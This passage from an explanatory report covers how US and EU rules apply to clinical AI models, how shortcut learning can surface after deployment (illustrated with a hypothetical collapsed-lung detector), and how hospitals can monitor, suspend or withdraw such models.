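The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices in general is less settled. The agency published a draft in January 2025 that covers risks and data throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA's agenda had put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list". Even when final, such guidance is a nonbinding recommendation.

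FDA guidance on planned model changes has been final since August 2025. A manufacturer can describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan and then make them without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A repair for the drain shortcut could reach hospitals faster if the plan covers it. But the model may also change after a hospital has validated it locally, so the hospital's contract should require notice of every new version.

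A transparency rule for predictive models in health record software is about to end. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must support "source attributes" for these models, including how developers validated them and checked their fairness. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information, presented in model cards, to a nutrition label. The HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive models. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027 (Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026)).

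According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC justified the change by citing developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with this information. That is a weak reason to remove the requirement, because the committee that chooses a model needs the information more than the doctor at the bedside does. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, a January 2026 *JAMA* article, advises hospitals to request model cards and bias data from vendors and to test on local data. Hospitals can still do this, but they will have to negotiate for the documents in their contracts.

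### What the EU's AI Act asks

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment. It also lists some uses directly, including triage of emergency patients. Four of its articles bear on shortcuts:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. Developers must examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
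- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to monitor it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider.

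None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's medical device law still applies.

None of these American or European rules expressly requires a test for shortcuts. Article 10 comes closest, but a developer that found no difference in accuracy between men and women could plausibly argue that it had examined the data for bias, even if it never compared patients with and without chest drains. A hospital that wants a test for shortcuts has to ask the developer for one or run it itself.

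### Shortcuts that appear after launch

A model can start to fail when clinical practice changes, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose the hospital uses the invented detector on every patient, and at first 60% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. The detector finds 96% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 55% of those without, or about 80% overall. Doctors then begin to manage small collapses without drains, and the share with a drain falls to 30%. The detector now finds only 0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 55% = 67% of collapsed lungs.

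Other changes, such as a hospital installing its first scanner of a different make, can expose a shortcut that local validation could not have detected. If a laboratory starts recording missing results as zero, a risk score may process the zeros as real measurements. If a ward begins to test every patient's lactate, a sepsis model that uses the test order as a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis will raise far more alerts. A model that retrains on local records, as the revised Epic model can, may also learn new shortcuts from care that its own alerts have changed.

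Monitoring should therefore track performance in each group in the deployment record as well as overall. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital, device generation or patient group. It recommends tracking calibration, alert and override rates, false alarms, further investigations and patient outcomes. Calibration deserves particular attention. In Kopanitsa's study of four deployed systems, cited in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, calibration degraded earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients.

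The software around a model needs monitoring too. In the radiology department described in *State of the AI*, a router uses the information stored with each image to select which algorithms to run. A new scanner that labels its images differently could cause the router to skip a model or send it the wrong images. In 2024, the department began writing a separate monitoring plan for each algorithm, including an analysis of possible hazards.

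### When to suspend or withdraw a model

The hospital should decide which results would make it suspend the model before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model. For the restricted detector, the hospital could review 50 untreated collapsed lungs every three months and suspend the detector if it had flagged fewer than 20. A detector that still finds 55% of these cases would fall below that limit by chance only about 1% of the time. If its sensitivity had dropped to 35%, a single review would lead to suspension about 72% of the time, but if it had dropped to 45%, only about 20% of the time. The check works only while radiologists read the X-rays the detector doesn't flag, because otherwise nobody would know about the cases it missed.

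A hospital could suspend a model, for all patients or only the affected ones, when any of these happens:

- A patient comes to serious harm and the model's output may have contributed.
- Performance in the worst-served group falls below the agreed limit.
- The alert rate or the share of missing inputs leaves the range seen in the silent trial.
- The hospital introduces a scanner, coding system or treatment policy that the validation did not cover.
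- The developer changes the model without notice.
- Clinicians begin to use the output for a purpose outside the record, such as ruling out disease.

Staff also need a plan for working without the model, or they will hesitate to switch it off. If an update caused the problem, the hospital may be able to return to the previous version. Otherwise the model stays off until someone has found the cause and repeated the relevant tests.

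A hospital should permanently withdraw a model if the repair fails, if the same failure returns, or if a simple baseline performs as well on current patients. It should also withdraw a model that it no longer has the staff or data to monitor, even if the model's last results were good.
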